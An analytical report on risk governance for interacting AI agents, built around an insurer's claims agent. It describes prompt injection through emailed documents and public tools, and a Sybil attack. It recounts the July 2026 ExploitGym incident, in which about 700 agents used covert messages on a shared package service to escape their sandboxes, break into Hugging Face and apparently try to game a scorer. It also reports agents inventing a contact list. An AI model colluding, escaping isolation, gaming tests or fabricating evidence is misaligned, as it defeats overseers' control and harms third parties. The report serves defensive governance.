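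Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment and accept common rules. They negotiate these rules themselves, or a platform sets them. For example, the insurer and its approved repair firms might use a booking platform where their agents arrange inspections and repairs.

In open environments, no one has authority over all the agents. The claims agent might look up building costs with a tool from a public directory, although the insurer has no agreement with the tool's publisher or other users.

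| Tier | Failure | Control | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | A misread invoice passes from the claims agent to the payments agent | Check the final payment against the original invoice | The insurer |
| Federated governance | The insurer's agent and a repair firm's agent mean different things by "authorised" | Define the term in the shared agreement | The participants together, or the platform |
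| Open environments | A public tool used by many companies starts to return hostile instructions | Sign each release of the tool, so that agents can check where it came from | The tool's publisher and the directory's operator |

The insurer can compare payments with invoices on its own because it holds both, but it has to agree with the repair firm on what "authorised" means. Suppose the insurer's agent marks a job as authorised to mean that an inspection may go ahead, and the repair firm's agent takes the word to cover the repair as well. The plumber then replaces a bathroom that nobody had agreed to pay for. A structured message with an authorisation field would not expose the mistake, because both agents used the field correctly by their own definitions.

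A signature on a public tool shows who published it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the tool is safe. SolarWinds' customers installed infected updates that carried a genuine signature. The insurer therefore has to treat the tool's output as untrusted, whoever signed it.

Companies can easily put a system in the wrong tier. A diagram of the insurer's claims process would show two agents, but a policyholder might use her own AI agent to write and send her claim. If she has logged in and accepted terms of use that the insurer can rely on her to follow, Reid and colleagues would class the interaction as federated. If the claim comes by email from an unknown sender, the claims agent is operating in an open environment, even though the insurer considers it an internal system.

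Some public sites already contain a lot of text that attackers wrote for agents to read. Reid and colleagues cite a count of 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. According to a separate disclosure, anyone could edit existing posts there, so an attacker could make a post malicious after a company had checked it.

In such an environment, the insurer can restrict its agent to narrow tasks and actions that do little harm, or let it deal with outsiders that follow voluntary standards and appear in shared identity registries. Reid and colleagues describe those registries as largely immature, so for now the insurer would be wise to restrict the agent.

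### Four practices under strain

Reid and colleagues identify four governance practices that become harder when agents interact: attribution, authorisation, oversight and evaluation.

Attribution means working out which agents caused an outcome, and which people or companies were behind them. Within the insurer, this mostly requires complete logs, although some harms have no decisive step because several reasonable actions combined to cause them. Each firm's log covers only its own systems, so the insurer and the repair firm can join their records only if both use the same identifiers for agents and jobs. Reid and colleagues also suggest that each firm cryptographically sign its records. A signature commits the firm to its account but doesn't prove that a recorded action happened.

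Authorisation means ensuring that each agent acts with a mandate from someone entitled to give it. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on a marketplace. During several days of negotiation, the company realises that it meant $10,000 and corrects the limit. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above $10,000. A manager could cancel the order if the buyer and seller were part of the same company, but in this case the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process, and the seller may already have shipped the goods.

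An agent's authority can also outlast the agent, because any sub-agents it created may keep working after the organisation shuts it down. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal on to every sub-agent and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails.

Oversight becomes harder because more agents produce more activity, and the explanation for one decision may be spread across several logs. The insurer can test its reviewers by slipping known errors into their queue, as Reid and colleagues suggest. If it planted 20 false payment requests in a week and clerks approved six, it would know that human approval was a much weaker control than it had assumed in the register. When activity spans several companies, reviewers may also see only part of the pattern. Each repair firm might notice one odd booking, while only the platform could see all two hundred.

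Evaluation has to cover the whole system, because agents that pass their tests separately can still fail together. The insurer can copy its claims and payments agents into a test environment and feed them delayed, damaged or contradictory messages. It can't add the repair firm's agent without the firm's cooperation. It could build a substitute, but the substitute would reflect the insurer's expectations of that agent, so the test would probably miss unexpected behaviour.

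### How errors spread

Suppose five agents handle each claim in turn. They read the letter, find the policy, assess the damage, calculate the payment and release the money. Each makes a mistake on 2 per cent of claims. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all five get a claim right is 0.98⁵, or 90.4 per cent. The chance of at least one error is therefore:

1 − 0.98⁵ = 0.096, or 9.6 per cent

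Five separate register entries would each show an error rate of 2 per cent, although nearly one claim in ten contains an error. Some of those errors are harmless, and a later agent may catch others before they lead to a wrong payment. But the insurer shouldn't count on later agents catching many, since those in Barrak's study corrected few.

The calculation also assumes that the agents make mistakes independently. That assumption fails if they share a model, because all five may misread the same faint decimal point. In the extreme case, they make mistakes on exactly the same claims. The chance of at least one error then falls to 2 per cent, but the agents are useless as checks on one another.

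| Expected number per 10,000 claims | Independent errors | Errors on the same claims |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the five agents makes an error | 961 | 200 |
| An agent and the agent that checks its work both make an error | 4 | 200 |

A real system would probably fall between these two columns. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 language models. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time. If each question had four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree only a third of the time. A second model is therefore worth having as a check, but using a different supplier does not make it fully independent of the first.

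Using different models doesn't help when the agents share bad data. If the policy database contains last year's limits, every agent that consults it will use the wrong limits. Agents can also create bad data. Reid and colleagues describe an episode in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a matching name. The other agents treated the file as proof that the list existed and spent four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

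This was one uncontrolled episode with models from 2025, so it can't provide a rate for a risk register. But the same thing could happen in an insurer's shared claims folder. One agent might save an empty file named "engineer's report", and another might approve the claim because the report appears to be on file. The insurer could reduce this risk by recording who created each file and from what source, and by having agents give less weight to files that other agents wrote.

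### Misplaced trust and false identities

Developers train language models to be agreeable to users, and the models tend to defer to other agents too. An insurer that has several agents discuss a disputed claim and vote may therefore still miss errors. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers added one persuasive, adversarial agent to a debate between agents. The group's accuracy fell by 10 to 40 percentage points, and more than 30 per cent of the group shifted towards a false answer.

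The experiment included an agent meant to mislead the others, so its figures are closer to a worst case than to an ordinary error rate. For the insurer, the worst case would be one agent on a panel reading an invoice with hidden instructions and arguing for paying it. Reid and colleagues recommend having each agent answer before it sees the others' answers. That would limit one agent's influence, but it wouldn't help if every agent had read the invoice.

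An attacker can also pose as many independent parties, which is called a Sybil attack. If the booking platform ranks repair firms by reports from customers' agents, a dishonest plumber could register fifty agents and have each one praise his work. Every agent would have valid credentials, so checking credentials would not expose him. The platform would have to link each agent to a verified person or company, and the insurer can't do that on a platform somebody else runs.

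The insurer also depends on others when authority passes along a chain. It authorises an inspection, the repair firm's agent passes the job to a subcontractor's agent, and that agent orders £3,000 of pipes on the insurer's behalf. The insurer can narrow permissions at every handover within its own systems, but beyond them it depends on the repair firm to pass on the inspection-only limit and on the subcontractor to enforce it.

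### What agent protocols check

Protocols give agents a common way to connect, but they give the insurer only part of the assurance it needs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced, carries messages and tasks between agents.

A June 2026 draft of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification makes authorisation optional. Developers who implement it do so at the transport level (the connection that carries the messages). It lets the agent's software make requests to a restricted server on behalf of the data's owner. An insurer whose vendor advertises MCP support should therefore ask whether the vendor has also implemented authorisation.

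In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, which discusses the July revision, Tabata (2026) points out that a typical deployment involves more than a user and an application, and that its trust relationships may cross several systems and organisations. Someone has to decide what the connecting party may do in each of those relationships.

Even with authorisation in place, a login identifies the account but not the purpose of the request, and the insurer's own database permissions have the same limit. This is also true of logins between agents, whether the messages travel over Agent2Agent or another channel. The insurer has to check the purpose itself, along with the content of any reply.

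The insurer also has to vet the tools. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute in which signs of AI authorship in tools on MCP servers rose from 6 per cent in early 2025 to 62 per cent a year later. The insurer therefore can't assume that a person has read a tool's code, although a tool isn't unsafe just because a coding agent wrote it.

### The Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart worked together to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit software flaws. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent a team to investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised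 message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service and downloaded four private code repositories.

Each agent ran in its own sandbox, a closed environment with no direct access to the internet. OpenAI intends agents to stay isolated from one another in most of its training and testing. But the agents sometimes needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to a shared package service. The service did not keep different users' activity separate, and agents found that they could leave messages in the names of its folders. Flaws in the same service later gave them a route to the internet. Someone who inspected the sandboxes one at a time could have found nothing wrong with any of them and missed the connection between them.

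Together the agents achieved things none could have managed alone, so a test of any single agent would have underestimated what the group could do. Wijk and colleagues found that some agents ran experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. One agent handed out much of the work. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received assignments that traced back to it.

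OpenAI describes several earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board on the package service. On 27 June, a monitoring alert led responders to another case, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. After the service failed on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, removed a shared credential from new work and blocked the flaws it had found. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the next day agents found another way to leave messages. OpenAI says that its incident-response leaders did not yet appreciate the significance of agents communicating. Staff had dealt with a compromised server, but nobody seems to have owned the risk that isolated agents were working together.

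The accounts differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says they were looking for solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could get it to accept false results. Greenblatt (2026) calls the attack an offshoot of the agents' efforts to help one another cheat. If Wijk and colleagues are right, keeping the answers off Hugging Face would not have removed the agents' main reason to break in.

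### Isolation in an ordinary company

An insurer can't infer from this that its own agents are likely to attack anyone. OpenAI had given the agents hacking tasks and switched off the safeguards it uses in its products. The model behind most of the activity was a research prototype that OpenAI did not plan to release, and it had already learned during training to use improvised channels. The agents could also work on a task for far longer than OpenAI's products allow.

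Many of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI, 198 of the test's 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among them. OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software it uses in production, and found that the agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. This result is preliminary and comes from the company's own experiments, but it suggests that the figure of 700 agents is a poor guide to ordinary use.

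However, one of the earlier episodes began with office work. On 8 May, during training, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet that referred to files on Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it tried to reach them through the package service. A claims agent can also face an impossible task, such as finding a policy that the customer holds with another insurer. The insurer can make a workaround less likely by giving the agent an approved way to report that it can't finish.

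Any company could make the same mistake about isolation. The insurer might list its claims agent and its recruitment agent as unconnected because neither can send the other a message. But if both can write to the same document store, either can influence the other. Forty agents make 780 possible pairs, which is too many to assess one by one. The insurer probably has far fewer shared folders, mailboxes, memory stores and software services. It could give each of these a register entry and an owner responsible for knowing which agents use it and what they can pass through it.

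OpenAI now recommends several independent controls for each security objective and has put separate network limits on the sandbox and on the infrastructure around it. The insurer could similarly restrict both what agents may write to a shared folder and what other agents may do with what they read there.

### Whether contracts cover other firms' agents

A procurement manager might object that supplier risk management already deals with other firms' agents. Companies have long relied on suppliers whose staff they can't supervise, and they use contracts to set standards and decide who pays when something goes wrong.

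This works reasonably well for rented agents and for partners on a shared platform. Reid and colleagues themselves rely on agreements for many of their federated controls, including common definitions, standards of conduct, joint testing and incident reports. They compare the arrangement to a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because both countries work within a shared framework.

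Agents can make and carry out a deal in seconds, while a contractual dispute might take months. The insurer might be able to recover the cost of an unwanted bathroom under a contract, but it can't retrieve bank details that an agent has already sent to another company. For payments, a waiting period would be more useful. If the platform held every payment to a new account for 24 hours, someone at the insurer would have time to stop it. The insurer would need the platform's operator to build that delay.

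Contracts also bind only the parties that sign them, and some failures involve agents whose owners have no agreement with the organisation. Reid and colleagues give the example of customers using agents to shop around in markets such as insurance. A small price cut by one insurer could lead thousands of agents to switch to it at once, and if it then raised its prices, they might all leave for the next one. This could happen without any agent malfunctioning or breaking a rule. Reid and colleagues propose that the marketplace impose delays and automatic pauses, because no seller can stop the cycle alone.

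In some cases the company that runs the agent profits from the harm. Pricing software can settle on high prices by responding to competitors' prices, without any agreement between the companies. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where margins rose by roughly 36 per cent in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted algorithmic pricing. That software did not use language models, but agents that do have behaved similarly in simulations. Supplier management would be unlikely to catch this, because the competitors aren't suppliers and the customers bear the cost. The insurer would need an entry for it under legal or conduct risk.

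Even an existing business relationship may not help at first. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face and says it got in touch as one on 17 July to find out whether the break-in had affected its data. It did not find evidence that its own agents might be responsible until 20 July. Neither company could have enforced a contract over the agents' conduct before someone worked out whose agents they were.

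The insurer's contracts with repair firms should therefore require prompt notice of incidents and records that help identify an agent's owner, such as a common job number in both firms' logs. Where the insurer can't identify the owner, it can still limit what its own agents accept from outsiders and what they may do in response. The head of claims would own any remaining risk.

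## How organisations carry out the revision and whether it reduces harm

An organisation can't score or restrict an agent it doesn't know about, so a revision starts with an inventory. McKinsey recommends including agents that business units are still piloting or only planning, and recording each one's model, hosting location, data sources, access rights and links to other agents. Department heads may not realise that software they already rent has gained an agent, so besides asking them, the organisation could search its identity system for accounts that no person uses and its bills for payments to model providers.

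Next, the insurer records what each agent can reach and what it depends on. For the claims agent, that means the mailbox, the customer database, the agent's memory, the payments agent and any folder that other agents can write to. Each agent also needs one named owner with the authority to switch it off. Kroll's *A New Risk Profile for a New Kind of System* warns of "ghost agents", forgotten agents that have no owner but still have valid credentials. The insurer should therefore record who will cancel each agent's credentials when the agent is retired.

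Choosing risk categories is worthwhile only once a company has an inventory of its agents. A company that starts with the taxonomy will probably copy somebody else's list and end up with headings for agents it doesn't have. With an inventory, an insurer can test its existing headings against real agents and add a new one only where a loss fits none of them, such as being unable to justify a refusal to a regulator.

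An organisation should set its thresholds before anyone scores the risks, because a team that has seen the scores can choose a threshold that spares it work. After scoring, the organisation attaches evidence to each control showing what was tested, when, and with what result. Khoo and colleagues suggest that developers declare their system's capabilities, risks and controls on a simple form, which a central governance team then checks.

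Finally, the insurer decides which events will reopen an entry between scheduled reviews. These events should include a new tool, a new model version, an incident and the departure of the owner.

### The claims agent's entry before and after

The table shows the register entry for the leak of bank details. The scores and test results are invented.

| Field | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Hidden instruction in an emailed document causes the claims agent to send customers' bank details to an outsider | Unchanged |
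| Category | Information security: unauthorised disclosure of customer data | Unchanged |
| Mechanism | Not recorded | Borrowed access |
| OWASP entries (2025 agent list) | Not recorded | Goal hijack; tool misuse; identity and privilege abuse |
| Systems involved | Not recorded | Claims mailbox, customer database, agent memory |
| Exposure before controls | 5 × 4 = 20 | 5 × 4 = 20 |
| Controls | Limit the database account to the open claim; hold outgoing emails that contain account numbers | Both of these, and block replies to any address not on file for the policy |
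| Evidence | None | 200 hostile test emails; no bank details reached an outsider |
| Exposure after controls | 4 × 2 = 8, against a target of 6 | 3 × 2 = 6, which meets the target |
| Time to detect a leak | Not recorded | One working day |
| Owner | Head of claims | Head of claims; the head of information security runs the controls |
| Next review | Not recorded | In 90 days, or after a new tool, model version, incident or owner |

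The category is the only part of the entry that belongs to the taxonomy, and it has not changed. Most of the practical difference comes from the new control and the evidence for it.

Even if real attacks were just like the test emails, 200 failed attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Attackers will also write emails that the testers didn't think of. For both reasons, a likelihood score of 3 is easier to defend than a 1.

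The insurer also needs a new entry for cases where the payments agent accepts a wrong figure from the claims agent. It can file this entry under payment error.

### Who settles a disputed category

Three teams could see the mistaken £12,000 payment as their responsibility. Security manages the agents' accounts. The model risk team, which checks the models an insurer uses for things like pricing, could claim it because a language model misread the invoice. The operational risk team could treat it as an ordinary payment error. After an expensive mistake, each might just as plausibly say that another team is responsible.

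Companies often respond by creating another committee. According to Gartner, more than half of organisations have set up AI governance committees separate from their existing ones. Such a committee can bring the teams together, but it can also become a fourth group claiming ownership of AI risk. Deloitte favours shared ownership, in which the chief information security officer helps the company see and contain AI risks across its functions without owning them all.

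When teams share ownership of a risk, someone still has to settle disagreements. The natural choice is whoever maintains the company-wide taxonomy, usually the chief risk officer or a risk committee, because they have to combine the categories for the board. Most cases could be settled in advance by a simple rule that the event determines the category and the manager who can stop the agent owns the risk. Under this rule, the overpayment would be a payment error owned by the head of claims. The model risk team would test how well the agent reads invoices, and the security team would restrict the agent's account.

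### What organisations have published about their own practice

Public accounts of actual revisions are scarce. GovTech Singapore developed ARC with the country's digital ministry and cybersecurity agency, but its introduction to the framework doesn't name any agency that has applied it or report any results.

A related change in how the Singapore government assigns controls is better documented. In GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*, GovTech's chief executive, Goh Wei Boon, describes a revision of IM8, the policy that governs technology in the public sector. The revision replaced uniform requirements with levels of controls that depend on a system's risk. A portal launched in 2024 turns the written requirements into machine-readable code, and system owners can check their systems against the requirements every day. GovTech has also issued a government-wide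 standard on common threats to agents and how to guard against them.

Daily automated checks are probably the only practical way to keep the evidence current for more than 2,000 government systems. An insurer could use similar checks to confirm each morning that the claims agent's account still opens only one record at a time, but it couldn't use them to confirm that a clerk reads the letters she approves.

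IMDA's framework now includes case studies too. Baker McKenzie (2026) says the 20 May update shows how organisations have applied the framework's advice on multi-agent systems, agents from outside suppliers and automation bias. MLex's *Singapore unveils updated agentic AI governance framework at ATxSummit* (2026) names PwC, Tencent, Workday and Google among the companies featured, and says more than 60 companies gave feedback. Case studies can show that a recommendation is workable, but not that companies that followed it had fewer incidents than those that didn't.

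Security chiefs have also written guidance for one another. More than 30 of them met weekly through the CyberRisk Collaborative, a membership group, to work out how companies can adopt agents safely, according to *CISOs Build Practical Playbook for Governing Agentic AI* (Damore, 2026). CyberRisk Alliance's *Agentic AI Executive Reporting Toolkit*, published in July 2026, condenses the result into a 90-day plan.

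| Period | Main tasks |
|---|---|
| Days 1 to 30 | Form a governance team, list current AI use, define risk tiers, draft a use policy, choose pilots |
| Days 31 to 60 | Settle the review process, build a control framework, set logging and access standards, train staff, begin pilots |
| Days 61 to 90 | Review the pilots, approve the first production uses, connect monitoring to the security operations centre, rehearse an incident |

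The plan schedules the inventory early, and its questions for executives include who owns the riskiest uses and how the company knows that agents behave as intended. But it doesn't include revising the risk taxonomy, so a company could finish all 90 days and still report its agents to the board under headings that obscure them. The plan also suits a company whose agents are awaiting approval better than an insurer whose claims agent is already paying claims. Subscribers get further templates, including an inventory tracker and a "kill switch" framework. The toolkit is useful evidence of what experienced practitioners recommend, but it doesn't describe what happened when any of them tried it.

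No bank, insurer or public body seems to have published versions of its own risk taxonomy from before and after a revision for AI agents. They have good reason not to, since attackers could learn from a risk register where an organisation thinks it is weak. The closest example from finance is a case study of AI security controls at the investment firm AllianceBernstein, but the security company Virtue AI published it.

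### The survey behind the 80 per cent

McKinsey's claim that 80 per cent of organisations have encountered risky behaviour from agents almost certainly comes from SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025), which gives the same figure and similar examples. SailPoint, which sells software that manages access for people and machines, commissioned the survey from Dimensional Research, and Business Wire carried the results in May 2025. All 353 respondents had security responsibilities at companies with at least 1,000 employees.

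SailPoint's survey asked respondents to select from a list the actions their company's agents had performed beyond their intended scope. The most common answer was access to unintended systems, at 39 per cent, and 23 per cent said an agent had revealed credentials. Twenty per cent said their agents had never performed an unintended action, and SailPoint subtracted this from 100 to get its headline figure of 80 per cent.

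The 80 per cent therefore includes any respondent who reported only that an agent had "utilized the internet", one of the listed options. A company with one minor episode counts the same as a company with fifty leaks. The chart also has no "don't know" category, although 10 per cent of respondents to another question didn't know whether agents had access to sensitive information.

It isn't clear whether the 80 per cent figure covers all the surveyed companies or only the 82 per cent that respondents said used agents. If it covers only the second group, about 66 per cent of all surveyed companies (0.80 × 0.82) reported an unintended action.

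SailPoint's other headline figure is that 96 per cent of respondents consider agents a growing security threat, but this combines the 66 per cent who answered yes with the 30 per cent who chose "No, but they will be in the future".

Some of the less quoted answers are more useful for planning a revision. Asked which teams knew about all the data that agents could access, 71 per cent of respondents named IT, 47 per cent compliance, 39 per cent legal and 34 per cent executives. If these figures are roughly right, the executives who accept a company's remaining risk often know less about it than the staff who set up the agents.

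*AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025), an entry in the OECD's public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, is about SailPoint's survey report. Anyone who counted the monitor's entries to estimate how often agents fail would therefore also count a vendor's survey.

### How an inventory became "visibility"

The other widely repeated figure changed meaning as it spread. Help Net Security's *AI went from assistant to autonomous actor and security never caught up* describes a briefing from the AIUC-1 Consortium, a group connected with the AIUC-1 certification standard. According to the briefing, 21 per cent of executives had complete visibility into agents' permissions, tool use or data access.

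The number appears to come from a survey by Akto, a company that sells software for finding and controlling agents. Akto's *The 2025 State of Agentic AI Security Report* (2025) found that 21 per cent of organisations had a fully maintained, up-to-date inventory of agents and MCP connections. Akto called this "visibility" in the headline of its press release. On 8 December 2025, Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported the figure as the share with complete visibility across agents' behaviour, permissions, tool use or data access, but a week later it again described the figure as the share with an inventory.

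An inventory lists an organisation's agents but does not show what they do, so the insurer could have a complete list and still not know what any of its agents did the day before.

Akto is also vague about its sample size, which it gives as more than 100 security leaders and architects on its report page but as "hundreds" in its press release (Akto, 2025). A random sample of 100 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. People who answer a security vendor's survey are probably not a random sample, so the real uncertainty is larger.

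SailPoint found that 44 per cent of companies had governance policies for agents. About six months later, Akto reported that 79 per cent had none, which leaves 21 per cent with one. Half the companies with policies are unlikely to have abandoned them in that time, so the two surveys probably differ because of who answered and what they were asked.

*The State of Agentic AI Security 2025* (Vineet, 2025) also reports that 60 per cent of organisations in Akto's survey had not carried out an AI or agent risk assessment in the previous 12 months. This figure has the same weaknesses as the 21 per cent, but respondents are at least likely to know whether a formal assessment took place.

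### Surveys from 2026

The newer surveys have larger samples or better questions, but most come from companies with something to sell. In January 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance collected 418 responses from IT and security staff. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. According to the Alliance, most enterprises reported strong visibility into their agents, yet 82 per cent had agents they hadn't known about. Respondents' confidence in their visibility is therefore weak evidence that their inventories are complete.

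Estimates of how many companies use agents differ widely. In a survey by the research firm Ponemon, published in March and reported by ASIS International, 38 per cent of respondents said their organisation had fully or partially adopted agentic AI. SailPoint reported 82 per cent the year before, but it asked about "any applications that utilize AI agents", so a single rented product would have counted. In Ponemon's survey, 43 per cent said they lacked proper controls for agents.

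Okta's *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026) asks security leaders to place their company on a scale from "reactive" to "advanced", with a description of each level. This is better than a yes-or-no question, which would force a company with basic policies but patchy visibility to overstate or understate its position. However, the answers are still self-reported, and Okta sells identity software.

A 2026 study, described in Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026), scored agents' defences instead of relying on self-reports. The headline is misleading because the 11 per cent includes only agents with both a large attack surface and strong defences, which leaves out well-defended agents with little exposure. Most of the 11 per cent are enterprise products that inherited their protection from older controls such as role-based access and audit, which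 supports the case for extending existing frameworks. But the scores don't measure how much harm the defences prevented.

Every survey that measured agent incidents in 2026 seems to have had a commercial sponsor. The vendor surveys are reasonable evidence that many companies have seen agents do things nobody intended, and that many have incomplete inventories. Neither these surveys nor a count of incidents can provide a likelihood for the claims agent's entry.

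### Whether a revision reduces harm

In March 2026, Sanmi Koyejo, who leads Stanford's Trustworthy AI Research Lab, told Help Net Security that no large studies had compared incident rates over time between organisations using technically specific frameworks and those relying on broader governance. He said the field was too new. No later study appears to have made this comparison.

Koyejo's admission is somewhat more credible because he has reasons to promote specific frameworks. His lab contributed to the AIUC-1 briefing, and he co-founded Virtue AI, which published the AllianceBernstein case study. He reports that early adopters get faster procurement, clearer audit readiness and less friction in regulated settings. These benefits are worth having, but a company could get all of them without preventing any leaks.

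He also compares specific controls on agents to multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. Multi-factor authentication reduced breaches in a way that general policy commitments had not, and he expects controls on agents to do the same. Nancy Wang, the technology chief of the security company 1Password, makes a similar point about narrow, short-lived credentials.

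Both are probably right about controls, but a taxonomy can reduce harm only indirectly. Multi-factor authentication itself stops a thief from logging in, while a new heading helps only if it leads someone to apply a control that the company would otherwise have neglected. Experiments such as the CaMeL tests show that a control works, but they don't show that revising a taxonomy makes companies more likely to use it.

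### A study that could settle it

Researchers could recruit companies that are willing to revise their taxonomies and draw lots to decide which go first and which wait a year. Without the lottery, careful companies would tend to adopt first, and researchers would mistake the effects of their general competence for effects of the revision. With the lottery, model updates and new kinds of attack would also affect the two groups about equally.

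Incident reports would be a poor measure of success, because a company that revises its taxonomy will probably improve its monitoring too. Suppose an insurer has 40 agent incidents a year and notices 10 of them. After the revision, it has 30 and notices 24. Its recorded incidents have more than doubled, although the real number has fallen by a quarter. Companies may also hide incidents from researchers to protect their reputations. Outside auditors could avoid both problems by checking a random sample of closed claims at every company against the original documents, and by sending every company's agents the same hostile emails.

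The study would have to be large to detect an effect on serious incidents. If one company in five had a serious incident each year and the revision halved that rate, researchers would need about 200 companies in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference within a year. It would be hard to find 400 companies willing to open their records and let a lottery decide when they carry out the revision.

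Ordinary errors are common enough to study on a smaller scale. To detect a fall in wrong payments from 2 per cent of claims to 1.5 per cent, researchers would need about 11,000 claims in each group, or more if errors cluster within teams. A large insurer could do this alone by randomly choosing which claims teams adopt the revision first. The teams still waiting might hear about the new controls and copy them, which would make the revision look less effective than it was.
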